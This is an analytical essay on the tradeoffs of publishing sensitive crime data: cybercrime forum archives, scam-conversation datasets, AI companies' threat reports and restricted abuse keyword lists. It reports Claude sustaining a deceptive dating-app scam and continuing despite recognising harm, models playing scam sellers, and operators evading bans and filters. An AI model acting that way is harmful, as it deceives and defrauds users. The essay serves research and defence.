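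Scraping can also break a forum's terms of service and bypass measures designed to block automated access. Pastrana and colleagues cite Martin and Christin, who argue that such terms are legally unenforceable on criminal marketplaces and that the benefits justify breaking them. This defence is reasonable for research on a site that mainly sells stolen cards, but weaker for a forum with large sections on games and programming.

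Forum databases that hackers have stolen and leaked need more care because they may contain private messages, email addresses and other records that ordinary visitors could not see. *Assessing Crime Disclosure Patterns in a Large-Scale Cybercrime Forum* (2026) used a database leaked about ten years earlier. The researchers obtained approval from two universities, removed as much identifying information as they could and did not name the forum. They considered the remaining risk minimal. Withholding the name avoids drawing attention to the leak but makes the results harder to check.

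### Who the contract leaves out

Contracts work best on people with something to lose, such as an academic who could lose a job and damage a university's relationship with Cambridge by leaking CrimeBB. Criminals can avoid the contract by reading the forums themselves or using data that others have published. Before CrimeBB existed, another team had openly released data from eight forums, including complete leaked copies of five.

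The contract also excludes people with good reasons to see the data. The centre shares the data with academics and needs an institution to sign, so a freelance journalist investigating a fraud or a small charity that helps victims would not normally qualify. Some universities also refuse to sign. Most countries have no licensed scholars, though the figures do not show whether researchers there were refused, gave up or never applied. Pankow and colleagues acknowledge that their survey leaves out failed applicants, because it covered only people who had obtained an agreement.

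*It Takes a Forum* (2026), a study of online communities that make fake sexual images of real people, restricts access in a similar way, but without a central archive. It publishes its methods but offers the full data only to academics who ask, to keep malicious readers from finding the tools involved. This is cheaper than running a centre, but each team has to vet applicants itself, and access may end when its members move on.

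Successful applicants can also face delays. Respondents to Pete and Chua's early survey, which had only 16 replies, praised the speed of access. In the 2025 survey, which had 44, 23.1% of those who rated the centre's response time were dissatisfied. One doctoral student sent a reminder after feeling that the centre had forgotten the application. Some delays come from the applicant's own university, but the centre also runs on short-term grants and now has several times as many users as in 2020.

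These delays slow replication, since a sceptical reader needs a licence to check even one post. But once licensed, the reader can work from the same archive as the original team, which was rarely possible when every group did its own scraping. Outsiders have used the centre's data to question its own researchers' conclusions. Those researchers had found that a UK advertising campaign, which warned potential customers that buying online attacks was illegal, stopped the growth of such attacks. A later study by Moneva and Leukfeldt of seven similar campaigns in six European countries found mixed effects and suggested that police visits to suspects might explain part of the British result.

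### How forum operators respond to scraping

Over nine months of collection, Pastrana and colleagues found that some forums did nothing to stop programs from copying their sites, while others frequently banned accounts at times, even when the program kept its connections to a minimum. HackForums also blocked connections from data centres until June 2017.

Closed forums take more precautions. Campobasso, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *You Can Tell a Cybercriminal by the Company they Keep*, studied 23 underground markets. One market asked about their hacking knowledge and reasons for joining. They also paid registration fees at two markets and bought premium subscriptions at five, so some of their money went to the people they were studying. Mischinger, Pastrana and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating and Comparing Discussion Topics in Multilingual Underground Forums*, had to copy an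 invite-only forum covertly because they would have been banned if detected. The full collection took five years and contains about 1.3 million posts, according to Mischinger, Pastrana and Suarez-Tangil.

These documented reactions are to scraping in general, and none of them shows that anyone changed their behaviour because Cambridge shared its archive. Operators also have to worry about police, security companies and rival forums, and the same defences work against all of them. CrimeBB itself may hold better evidence. A licensed researcher could search it for posts that mention the centre and see whether members discussed leaving or changing their usernames.

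Members have moved some of their business elsewhere. Hassane Amadou, Legout and colleagues attribute the near-disappearance of new payment addresses on HackForums to criminals moving their negotiations to encrypted services such as Telegram. Fear of being watched may have contributed, but so may police takedowns and the convenience of a phone app. The centre now collects data from Telegram too, but cannot see deals made in private messages.

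## Datasets of scam conversations and fraud scripts

Datasets of scam conversations show what scammers say to their victims, unlike the forum posts in CrimeBB, which offenders write to one another. This makes the conversations more useful than the posts for building a detector and possibly for running a scam. Four research teams published studies of such conversations in 2026. They worked with similar material, but one released little more than a sample dialogue and another released complete logs.

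### What the four teams made and released

Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Conversational Scams*, released the least. They paired eight language models as scammer and victim in every combination, including each model with itself, and generated 18,648 dialogues of up to ten turns, roughly half in English and half in Chinese. The scams were of ten common types that China's Ministry of Public Security had described publicly, such as fake investments and calls from fake police officers. Two annotators checked how each dialogue ended. The victim gave in in 4.1% of the Chinese dialogues and 5.4% of the English ones, about 900 in total. The team does not currently plan to release the dialogues, because someone could use them to train or improve a malicious model. It instead published statistics, descriptions of the tactics, one attacker prompt and one shortened dialogue in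 which the scammer succeeded.

*SCRIPTMIND* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) used transcripts of 571 real calls from 2015 to 2019 in which the callers posed as South Korean prosecutors and claimed to have found the victim's bank account during a criminal investigation. *Law & Order* (Kim, Gim and colleagues, 2025) had already published the transcripts in a collection of test data for police uses of AI, with names, addresses and account numbers removed or masked. *SCRIPTMIND* used them to train models that read part of a call, judge whether it is a scam, predict the caller's next line and explain its purpose. The researchers kept the trained models inside a closed police network because criminals could use them to write scam calls.

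In *Beyond Detection*, Xu, Zafar and colleagues (2026) generated 300 artificial conversations about renting a home, a fifth of them legitimate, and tested whether five language models would protect the renter. The models intervened in 0% to 96.3% of the scams. In August 2026 the team planned to publish the conversations, correct answers, prompts and scoring code, subject to a dual-use review, which checks whether material made for defence could also help attackers. The team was concerned because the conversations contain examples of persuasion and redirected payments.

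*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) had ten models play the seller in a common marketplace scam, in which the item is free, the buyer pays for delivery in advance and nothing arrives. Each model also played the buyers, and had 30 conversations as the seller with each of four buyers, from trusting to wary. Of the 1,200 conversations, 737 (61%) ended with the buyer paying in advance. Squire published the prompts, code, labels and transcripts, and attached the run logs to version 1.0 of the benchmark on GitHub. Squire's reasons are that security companies and consumer agencies already describe this scam, and that nobody could reproduce the results without the prompt. These reasons justify publishing the prompts better than publishing the transcripts, for which Squire gives no separate justification.

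| Project | Conversations | Victim | Public | Held back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | 18,648 artificial dialogues | Language models | Statistics, tactics, one prompt, one shortened dialogue | The other dialogues |
| *SCRIPTMIND*, Kim and colleagues | 571 real calls | Real people | Transcripts, through *Law & Order* | Trained models |
| Xu and colleagues | 300 artificial conversations | Artificial renter | Examples in the paper | Full set, pending review |
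| Squire | 1,200 artificial conversations | Language models | Prompts, code, labels, transcripts, logs | Nothing |

The Korean transcripts are easy to get. In July 2025 the GitHub page for *Law & Order* linked to a copy on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, and gave code for loading it. The licence forbids commercial use, which restricts a bank or phone company building a product with the transcripts but would hardly deter a scammer. The *SCRIPTMIND* paper's link for data and code is a placeholder, so readers cannot use it to get the 22,712 training examples that the team made from the calls.

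### What strategy families tell a defender

Yuan and colleagues provide a list of strategy families in place of their dialogues. A strategy family is a group of tactics that serve the same purpose in a conversation, whatever words the speaker uses. For example, an agent who mentions that only two flats remain and a caller who warns that an account will close at noon are both creating urgency.

To find the families, the team joined all of the scammer's lines in each dialogue into one document. Software turned each document into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then grouped documents with similar numbers into topics. Two researchers read examples and decided which families each topic belonged to. Their agreement was 0.77 on Cohen's kappa, which is read the same way as Krippendorff's alpha. The team did the same with the victims' lines and found ten families for each role. These are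 the scammers' families, with the share of dialogues in each language.

| Family | What the scammer does | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel shift | Moves the conversation to a private app | 84% | 81% |
| Credential engineering | Shows qualifications or procedures that look official | 84% | 78% |
| Urgency | Leaves little time to check | 78% | 51% |
| Reciprocity | Gives a small reward to create an obligation | 56% | 45% |
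| Payment engineering | Presents a transfer as a routine fee or deposit | 49% | 38% |
| Information harvesting | Asks for sensitive details | 45% | 49% |
| Sunk-cost trap | Uses earlier payments to get further ones | 40% | 37% |
| Threat of loss | Warns of serious consequences | 32% | 24% |
| Rapport | Builds a personal bond | 20% | 17% |
| Authority pressure | Presents compliance as compulsory | 18% | 23% |

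These figures are useful even without the dialogues. A phone company writing advice for its customers could start by warning about requests to move to a private app, which are common in both languages. A filter that relies on urgency would probably miss more of the Chinese scams than the English ones. The figures also limit how often two tactics can occur together. In English, urgency (78%) and channel shift (84%) add up to 162%, so a rule that requires both would catch at least 62% of the dialogues and at most 78%. In Chinese, the same rule would catch only between 32% and 51%.

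Answering other questions requires the dialogues themselves. The published tables give success rates by model and language but not by strategy family, so they do not show whether urgency helped the scammers. They also leave out genuine conversations, so they do not show how well urgency distinguishes scams from honest chats. If 30% of genuine customer service chats mention a deadline, urgency is 2.6 times as common in the English scam dialogues as in genuine ones. If 70% do, it is barely more common, and a filter that relied on it would interrupt many chats with honest companies.

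The percentages also depend on the team's method. Each dialogue has only one topic, and 78% is the share of dialogues whose topic the researchers linked to urgency, so some of those dialogues may contain no urgent sentence. The team grouped the English and Chinese dialogues separately, which could account for part of the gap between 78% and 51%. The attacker prompt in the appendix also tells the model to pressure the victim with a deadline and to suggest another app. If the other prompts do the same, the high figures for those tactics partly reflect the researchers' instructions. Outsiders could check all of this if they had the dialogues.

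Xu and colleagues included genuine conversations in their dataset for comparison. They started with 20 rental situations and wrote five versions of the facts for each. One version is legitimate. In the other four, the contact either lacks the authority they claim, has no control over the property, offers too little evidence, or sends the renter to an unauthorised payment or application site. Each version appears in three styles: with obvious warning signs such as time pressure, in neutral language, and in polished professional language. Style alone therefore doesn't distinguish the scams from the genuine conversations.

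This design revealed a weakness that counting tactics would have missed. Meta's Llama 3.1 intervened in 32.5% of the scams with obvious warning signs but only 17.5% of the neutral ones, although the underlying facts were the same. It also interrupted 31.7% of the genuine conversations. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 intervened in 96.3% of the scams and 1.7% of the genuine conversations. But in a smaller test about job offers, it interrupted 17 of the 20 genuine conversations, so a good score on one subject is weak evidence of performance on others.

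Strategy families may be most useful as a shared set of labels. A bank that cannot release its customers' calls could label them with the same ten families and publish separate counts for scam and genuine calls. Other organisations could then see which tactics distinguish the two without reading anyone's conversation. This would require different organisations to apply the labels in the same way, and so far the evidence of agreement comes from two researchers on one team.

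### What a corpus adds when models can write the dialogue

Yuan and colleagues withhold the dialogues because they worry that someone could train a malicious model on them, but they give no example of anyone doing so with such data. How much weight this worry deserves depends on what offenders can already get elsewhere.

Outlines of scams are easy to find, partly because police forces publish them. Yuan and colleagues took their scenarios from a police ministry's website, and *SCRIPTMIND* uses calls from recordings that the South Korean police released. In December 2025, the same police force began a campaign that used wanted posters with a QR code so that people could listen to a suspected phone scammer's voice and send in tips, according to Asia Business Daily's *National Police Agency Launches "Voice Phishing Suspect Voice Tip Campaign"*.

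Fluent scam dialogue is also easy to generate. Squire's instructions briefly described the seller's aims without using the word "scam" or including sample conversations. This was enough for eight of the ten models to play the seller in almost every conversation, while xAI's Grok refused in all 120 of its conversations. When a model played the seller, 73% of the simulated buyers paid in advance, typically within three turns. Generating all the conversations cost $18.12. Criminals have used models in a similar way, and one of Anthropic's threat reports includes a romance scam bot among its cases.

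At Squire's average cost, generating Yuan and colleagues' 18,648 dialogues would cost about $280. The true figure is probably higher because their dialogues were longer, but it would still be small for a criminal group. Squire also had a language model sort the conversations by how they ended, at a cost of no more than $15.39, and it agreed with a human coder on 94% of a sample of 100. Withholding artificial dialogues would therefore do little to slow a capable offender.

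One fluent message adds almost nothing to what a scammer already has. Thousands of examples with reliable outcome labels could add more, because they might show which approaches work. Suppose nine approaches each persuade one person in 100 to pay, and the tenth approach persuades four in 100. After 100 attempts with each, the best one may not stand out, because an ordinary approach can get three payments by luck. Identifying the best one with reasonable confidence takes about 400 attempts with each, or 4,000 in all. A large scam operation has probably made that many already, so the labels would mainly help newcomers.

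Even for newcomers, the labels are useful only if the victims in the dataset behave like real people. In Yuan and colleagues' English dialogues, scammers succeeded 0.8% of the time when DeepSeek-R1 played the victim and 16.5% of the time when Qwen-Max did. The record of what worked on Qwen-Max therefore mostly reflects that model's weaknesses.

Squire's buyers were even more artificial, because their instructions stated what would persuade them. The three less wary buyers paid in 87% to 92% of the conversations in which the model played the seller, which left the models little room to improve. The wariest paid in only 21%. Its instructions were to pay if the seller seemed to be a real person it could find again, so some models made up a name or phone number. The logs record this as a success, but it mainly shows that the buyer followed its instructions. Squire warns against treating the payment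 rates as estimates for humans, and advises real buyers to regard any name or number in a chat as unverified.

Records of what happened to real victims are more sensitive. *PreScam*, the benchmark built from reports to BBB Scam Tracker, records whether the scammer succeeded, while the labels on the Korean calls give the purpose of the caller's lines but not whether the victim lost money. A scammer could probably learn more from *PreScam*'s 11,573 cases than from Yuan and colleagues' larger collection, although the BBB reports were already public.

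Outcome labels help defenders for the same reason. A bank could use them to decide which calls to interrupt first. In Squire's study, they revealed protective behaviour that a count of refusals would have missed. Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol Pro almost never refused to play the seller, but they agreed to payment on delivery in 41, 88 and 29 of their 120 conversations respectively, so those buyers risked no money upfront. Because Squire released the transcripts, other researchers can check whether each of those conversations ended safely.

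### Training a model on real calls

The *SCRIPTMIND* experiment was meant to help victims, but it is directly relevant to the concern that scam dialogues could improve a malicious model. The team further trained seven small models that anyone can download on examples from the Korean calls. It then gave each model part of a call and asked it to predict the scammer's next line. Another language model scored the predictions from 0 to 1 by how well they matched the meaning of the real line, and its scores correlated strongly with those of two human experts.

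The best model's score rose from 0.42 before training to 0.68 after. OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o, without this training, scored 0.45. All seven small models improved, by 0.11 to 0.35. A model that can predict a scammer's next line can also write one, so these results are laboratory evidence that training on a corpus can add to what a model is able to do.

The models largely learned one script. Kim and colleagues labelled each of the callers' main steps and counted how often one followed another. For 251 pairs of steps, the second followed the first more often than chance would explain. In one case, callers went from stating the purpose of the call to the same opening question 291 times. The callers were evidently working from similar instructions, and a model can score well by learning the usual order. The score does not measure whether the predicted line would persuade anyone.

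Other evidence suggests that training on the calls would now add less. GPT-4o is a 2024 model, and the test did not give it transcripts to read, which would have been a simpler way for an offender to use them than training a model on them. The gap is also much smaller in the scores published with *Law & Order*, where GPT-4o scored 0.70 on completing scam scenarios and the best small models scored 0.71. The two sets of scores may not be directly comparable, but a large advantage from the calls should probably have appeared in both.

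Keeping the trained models inside the police network therefore protects less than it seems to, because the transcripts are public and the training took about 30 hours on two graphics processors. The paper's appendix also sets out the steps of the scam with sample lines, which may be more useful to a beginner than a model. *Korean Voice Phishing Detection Dataset with Multilingual Back-Translation and SMOTE Augmentations*, by Moussavou Boussougou, Hamandawana and Park, offers a separate collection of Korean calls through the data-sharing site IEEE DataPort. Withholding the models still stops people who could download one but could not train one. It does little about a call centre that already has its own, more recent script.

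The defensive gains are clearer in laboratory tests than among people. Training raised the best model's accuracy at recognising scams from 71% to 98%, compared with 90% for GPT-4o, and reduced false alarms from 21% of the test cases to 1%. But all the genuine calls followed a single scenario, in which a police officer summons someone to an interview. The model might do worse on calls from banks, employers or relatives.

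Kim and colleagues also tested whether the predictions make people more suspicious. They told 90 adults that a call might be a scam or genuine, then played them a simulated scam call in five stages. A third received no warning, a third received one warning when the caller asked for bank details, and a third saw a prediction of the caller's next line at every stage. At the last stage, average suspicion on a seven-point scale was 4.43 with no warning, 5.63 with one warning and 5.73 with predictions.

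The team concluded that the predictions worked better than a single warning, but the two groups differed by only 0.10 points at the last stage and 0.27 at the stage before. With 30 people in each group and answers that varied by about two points, differences that small could easily be due to chance. The team had also shown participants only the predictions it judged accurate. The results suggest that warnings of some kind help, but not that a warning needs a model trained on scam transcripts.

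Little evidence suggests that publishing the transcripts affected crime in either direction. In July 2025, two months after the GitHub page for *Law & Order* appeared, no other user had bookmarked or copied it, although people could have downloaded the data from Hugging Face without leaving a trace on GitHub. Asia Business Daily's *Police Take Strict Action Against Livelihood Crimes* reports that South Korean police announced in June 2026 that losses from phone scams had halved so far that year. In the same announcement, police described moving 1,907 riot officers to front-line departments. Without a comparison between the prosecutor scam and one that the dataset left out, the fall is not evidence that publication helped or was harmless.

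### How publication can spoil a test

Publishing scam conversations can also make them less useful for testing models. Squire's scenario always involves the same patio set for sale in Atlanta, and developers may now train on it by accident. A later model might then refuse because it recognises the patio set, but still help with the same scam when the item is a bicycle. Even before the release, the seller suspected a test in 90 of the 934 conversations with readable reasoning, and in nine of Opus's conversations the clue was an example.com payment address. Squire recommends keeping private versions of the scenario for future tests.

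Xu and colleagues face a similar problem because they plan to release the correct answers along with the conversations. They will also publish hashes so that users can confirm they have the original files, but hashes cannot show whether a model has already trained on those files. Publishing some of the rental situations for development and keeping the rest private for testing would reduce the problem, though outsiders would then have to trust whoever ran the private tests.

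Keeping every conversation private would also deprive developers of the shared tests they need to find out what their models get wrong. In *Towards Safer Calls for Everyone*, Kang, Choi and colleagues tested models on a new benchmark of phone scam conversations. Some large models did consistently well on several tasks, but accuracy remained low on identifying a call's topic and recognising the conversation's structure.

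## What AI companies publish about the misuse of their models

Public datasets of scam conversations are mostly artificial or several years old. AI companies hold more recent material, because some scammers use the companies' chatbots to write to their victims. The companies publish very little of this material directly, but they issue threat reports that describe selected cases of misuse they found and stopped.

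OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had been publishing reports on the misuse of its models for two years when *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) came out in February. Anthropic, which makes Claude, issued three in 2025 and another in September 2026. Scams recur in both series. The fraud cases in Anthropic's August 2025 report include an online shop for stolen payment cards and a romance scam bot. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a fake dating agency that targeted young men in Indonesia, partly through a chatbot.

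### Anthropic's dating-app case

Anthropic's September 2026 report, *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, describes a China-based studio that built more than 20 dating apps. The studio advertised its service as fully human, but Claude ran about three in four of the profiles. The others belonged to real people whom the studio paid per message, video call or social media follow. Their live calls helped convince users that the apps were genuine. Another company's model suggested replies for these workers to tap. Users in the United States had a limited allowance of messages and bought more with in-app coins.

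The studio instructed Claude never to admit that a profile was automated, to deflect requests for photos or calls, and to move each conversation through a fixed series of stages. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic counted more than 4,700 of these personas, which exchanged roughly 2.36 million messages with at least 25,000 people. That is an average of at most 94 messages per person, or nearly seven a day, so many users probably had long conversations.

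Claude stayed in character in effectively all the exchanges that Anthropic sampled. The instructions resembled those of an ordinary companion app, and no single conversation showed the payments or the deception. In a few cases Claude recognised the harm in its reasoning, including when users disclosed a serious illness, but continued anyway. Another AI company could learn from this that a filter reading one conversation at a time would probably miss such a scheme, but that checking how many personas one customer runs might find it.

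Anthropic also published web domains, a network address, the technical names of two apps and ten brand names, which other defenders can block or look up. It left out the full instructions, the number and details of the banned accounts, how much users paid, and what first drew its attention to the studio. There is good reason to keep detection thresholds secret, because operators could stay just below them. If Anthropic had announced that it reviews any account running 50 or more personas, the studio could have put 49 on each account and fitted all 4,700 into 96 accounts. It was already rotating its access through resellers.

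### OpenAI's Cambodian case

OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026), published on 31 July, describes a network that probably operated in or around the Cambodian border city of Poipet. Its members ran romance, investment and gambling scams and posed as police officers demanding fines. They often combined schemes, for example by using a dating profile to build trust before proposing an investment in cryptocurrency or gold.

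ChatGPT played a smaller part than Claude did in the dating apps. People in the network used it to write and translate messages, create fake profiles and make images of forged documents. They also used it for office work, such as staff announcements and records of workers' debts and fines. Some conversations mentioned detention and escape attempts, which suggests some of the scammers were victims of trafficking.

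OpenAI divides the scams into three steps, which it calls the ping (making contact), the zing (stirring emotion) and the sting (taking money). It lists warning signs, such as requests for secrecy and deposits to unlock a reward. It estimates from the scammers' own messages that they may have contacted hundreds of people, some of whom lost thousands of dollars, but it could not verify the losses. It does not publish the number of accounts it banned, the prompts, or any domain or account names that readers could block.

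| | Anthropic: dating apps | OpenAI: Cambodian network |
|---|---|---|
| Scheme | Paid chat with fake people | Romance, investment, gambling, police impersonation |
| Model's role | Held the conversations | Wrote and translated messages, made images, did office work |
| Scale | At least 25,000 people in two weeks | Possibly hundreds of people |
| Details others can block | Domains, network address, app names | None |
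| Response | Bans, details sent to Apple, Google and AI companies | Bans, details sent to industry partners and authorities |

### Where the withheld details go

Both companies give some of the information they do not publish to organisations that can act on it. Anthropic told Apple and Google who published the apps and how the apps hid features during store review. It also told other AI companies how the studio had used their models. OpenAI does not name the partners and authorities it informed. Its investigation began with a lead from WhatsApp, so it also receives information from other companies.

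AI companies have a more formal arrangement through the Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit that they support. Its members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share information, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* describes as restricted to members. The information must concern one of three subjects:

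- weaknesses in AI models, such as jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards
- threats, meaning attempts to gain unauthorised access to a model or to manipulate it
- capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks.

Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted safety and security uses of shared information. A company that receives a rival's collection of jailbreaks may use it to test its own model, improve its filters or generate training examples that close a known gap, but not simply to make a better product. The brief does not set out what happens to a company that breaks the rules. The Forum's progress update, *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* (February 2026), adds that the exchange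 is confidential, protects intellectual property and complies with antitrust law, which limits what competitors may agree among themselves. Unlike the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's licence, which mainly protects the people whose posts are in its archive, the Forum's terms also have to protect companies from one another.

Romance scams do not fit these categories easily. The Forum's announcement lists biological, chemical, nuclear and advanced cyber threats but not fraud. The dating-app studio's use of resellers to get around Anthropic's access rules might count as unauthorised access, but its methods of deceiving users probably would not. The Forum has also helped notify researchers at other member companies about OpenAI's threat reports, so those researchers may have learned of some scam cases that way. Companies probably still share most details about scams directly, as Anthropic did, or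 through the exchanges that platforms, banks and telephone companies run.

The Forum keeps the scope narrow so that the teams who receive the information can use it. According to the progress update, members have exchanged jailbreak collections and other material that improved their safeguards. The Forum has published no figures or worked examples that would let outsiders judge the improvement. In February it planned to try sharing with non-member companies, starting with other developers of advanced AI, and in May it was still working on this. It also plans to share tools that it considers too sensitive to publish.

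Legal uncertainty also affects what companies share. In *Testimony of Chris Meserole*, Meserole (2026), who directs the Forum, told a US House subcommittee that companies need clear guidance on what antitrust and export control law allows. He also wanted the government to explain when it might have to disclose information that companies had volunteered. According to the Forum's May brief, companies will share less if telling other companies about a problem triggers a duty to report it to a regulator.

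### What readers can check and use

Companies decide which cases the public sees. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases it found, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". Readers therefore cannot tell from the reports how common romance scams are or whether they are increasing. Anthropic calls the dating apps a "cousin" of its 2025 case, in which someone ran a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for other scammers. The dating app operation was much larger, but that could reflect better detection as much as a change in crime.

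Companies may also have commercial reasons for what they choose to publish. Anthropic's September report has a long section accusing Chinese competitors of secretly using Claude's answers to train their own models, which is a business problem for Anthropic as well as a security problem. But Anthropic also reported that Claude played along with a deception in nearly every exchange it sampled, which suggests that the company was not only trying to advertise its safeguards.

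Outsiders can check only small parts of these accounts. A reader can look up one of the published domains, but only Anthropic and the studio have the records that would show whether Claude wrote 2.36 million messages. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026), a study of how people write stories with chatbots, makes the same complaint about the statistics that companies publish on ordinary use. Sometimes another company provides partial confirmation. For example, Anthropic cites a Microsoft report on the same method of stealing data through hotel wifi in its account of a Russian espionage group, but it cites no such report in its account of the dating apps.

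The reports are least useful to small organisations. A charity could use OpenAI's three steps to advise the public, but a bank could not use them to stop a payment, because they identify no account. Anthropic's list is more practical, though it may go out of date quickly. Anthropic observed the network address in April and published it in September, by which time the studio could have replaced it. Apple and Google received details that Anthropic did not publish, but a small dating site has to rely on the public list.

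The companies say they publish to help others. Anthropic hopes that other developers will recognise similar patterns and that governments and civil society will understand new threats better. OpenAI's stated aim in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) is to strengthen defences across the internet. The companies also have good reasons to withhold some details. Anthropic lists only infrastructure that it believes the studio controlled, which reduces the risk that readers will block services innocent customers also use. In its cases about biological research, it withheld the names of scientists' institutions because the scientists may have meant no harm and identifying them could put them in danger. Some of OpenAI's Cambodian users may have been captives, so publishing their account names could have exposed victims.

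These reasons do not explain why the companies publish so few totals. OpenAI could have given the number of accounts it banned in Cambodia without identifying anyone. Either company could publish how many scam operations it stopped each quarter and how it chose the ones it described. An independent auditor could check the companies' reports against a sample of the logs under a confidentiality agreement, without giving offenders new information.

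### Public collections of real conversations

Researchers have tried to study real chatbot use without the companies' help. *LMSYS-Chat-1M* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) is a public dataset of a million conversations that people had with 25 models on a free website. Visitors had to accept terms that allowed publication. The team tried to remove conversations containing personal information but kept the unsafe ones intact so that others could study them. An automatic filter from OpenAI flagged 54,427 conversations, about 5%, and the dataset includes its results.

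The filter's verdicts helped defenders. The team trained a small model on flagged messages, and its score on a difficult moderation test rose from 0.35 to 0.65 out of 1, close to GPT-4's 0.71. The verdicts on the models' replies could also help an attacker pick out the jailbreaks that worked, of which the team counted 109 against GPT-4. Most of these prompts are probably of little use against current models.

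*ToxicChat* (2023), a smaller collection of labelled user messages, warns that attackers might use it to find messages that get past filters trained on it. Its compilers released it anyway because popular chatbots then had unreliable filters or none. They reported no case of such misuse.

WildChat, a later collection, offered free access to ChatGPT in return for permission to publish the conversations. Its compilers mask personal details that software detects, label toxic prompts and redact material when users ask. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* still found plenty of explicit and toxic text in it. The paper also linked conversations that seemed to come from one person using several network addresses, so masking names does not stop others from connecting a user's chats. *ShareChat* (Yan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gathered 142,808 conversations that users had made public through share links,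 masked personal details and released the collection publicly. OpenAI's filter flagged 2.9% of its user messages, compared with 6.05% in WildChat.

*sharetrawl* (2026) extends ShareChat but deliberately keeps harmful text, because its compilers think removing it hinders research on misuse. By September 2026 it held 244,484 conversations from nine chatbot services, and language models had flagged as harmful 6.15% of those they scored. The compilers approve each request for access by hand. Recipients must agree not to identify anyone, pass the data on or use it commercially, and must delete any conversation that the compilers report removing. The policy of keeping harmful text does not cover material that sexually exploits children. An automatic screen checks for such material before every weekly update and holds back anything it cannot clear.

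The collection also includes hashes of the links that have appeared in it, so recipients can check for a link without downloading the conversations. This list is behind the same gate, so someone who regrets sharing a conversation would have to apply for access to use it. If they ask for removal, the next update also deletes the conversation from earlier versions. As with CrimeBB, the original pages may still be online outside the gate, which mainly restricts access to the collected text and to the labels that would let someone go straight to the 1,173 conversations marked as jailbreaks.

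Researchers who reuse these collections now often avoid republishing the text. *Informal Learning Emerges in Everyday Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) directs readers to the original collections and shares only labels, statistics and two de-identified excerpts. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* uses "rehydration", in which recipients fetch the text from the official WildChat release. They should not be able to get conversations that WildChat has removed this way. *The Prompt Is Not the Query* (2026) argues that conversation logs are so hard to anonymise that publishers have to rely on controlling access and releasing less. The older open releases are still in use, however. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (November 2026) uses ShareChat and WildChat data that end in 2025.

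These collections are of little use for checking the companies' scam reports. They contain conversations that users agreed to have published or shared themselves, and an organised scammer has little reason to do either. The dating-app studio connected its own software to Claude, so its conversations would not have had share links. *sharetrawl* labels 6,807 conversations "deception", but it used a language model to assign the label, and it warns that people tend to share whatever is funny, impressive or outrageous.

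### Whether offenders respond to the reports

A threat report could teach offenders a scheme that works. Anthropic's account of the dating apps explains how a few real people can make thousands of automated profiles more believable, and a newcomer might copy the idea. The same passage can teach dating sites and their users that one genuine video call is weak evidence that the other profiles are real.

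The closest thing to a documented case of attackers copying a published report involves hacking. In November 2025, Anthropic described how a suspected state-sponsored group had used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same method among every class of attacker it investigated. This is consistent with attackers having copied the report, but Anthropic does not claim that they did, and notes that publicly available tools such as PentAGI provide much of the same machinery. The case is not a documented reaction to the report because there is no evidence that an attacker read it.

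There is much better evidence that offenders adapt to bans and filters than that they adapt to published reports. In May 2026 Anthropic banned the operator of a service that gave biology researchers covert access to Claude from regions where Anthropic does not offer it. The operator was back within days, and later changed the software so that questions Claude would refuse went to more permissive models. When Anthropic banned one group of accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to another group. Offenders who have just lost an account already know about the ban, so a public report probably gives them little extra help, though other groups could learn more from it.

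Some offenders read security publications, as the Conti leaks showed. Anthropic describes a more recent case in which an attacker linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters appeared to collect reports from HackerOne, a service through which researchers tell companies about software flaws, while preparing attacks on particular targets. At least some scammers probably read threat reports too, but these examples do not show that reading them changes what scammers do.

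The effect of publishing would be hard to measure because companies usually ban the accounts first. If the dating-app studio had abandoned all its domains in October, the cause could have been the bans, the report or action by Apple and Google. A company could separate some of these effects by publishing a random half of an operation's domains first and comparing how soon the operator dropped each half. This would withhold useful information from small defenders for a few weeks.

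## Restricted lists of code words, blocked links and image fingerprints

Charities that fight child sexual abuse give technology companies lists of exact code words, web links and image hashes, but tell the public only what kinds of entry the lists contain. AI companies, by contrast, publish accounts of misuse but hold back most of the details that would help others block it.

### The Internet Watch Foundation's lists

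The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF) is a UK charity that finds images and videos of child sexual abuse online and works to remove them. People who trade this material often use words that look innocent or meaningless to everyone else, and IWF collects these words in a keyword list. Companies use the list to moderate chat, filter search results so that people do not come across criminal content by accident, and identify files or domains that need investigation.

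The list grew from 453 words and phrases in 2019 to 5,247 in December 2020, according to IWF's *Keywords list*, after a research project funded by Nominet, the company that runs the .uk internet domain. IWF (2020) reported that its analysts found the new terms by reading chat logs and newsgroup conversations for phrases that nobody used elsewhere. Rules forbade the analysts to ask anyone for information. Some of the terms indicate abuse on their own, while others do so only alongside another listed term. IWF's *Our Dynamic Lists* gives exact 2025 figures for links and hashes but no current size for the keyword list, which it says continues to expand.

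IWF updates the keywords every month and supplies them only to licensed members. It had more than 200 members in 2025, and users of the list include social networks, games companies, web hosts and payment services. Sophos' *AI helps experts find thousands of child sexual abuse imagery keywords* reports that IWF keeps the list private because it does not want to show offenders what it knows. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, tells its customers that the keywords help to identify and locate abuse content. A published list would also help offenders find that content, including people who are new to it.

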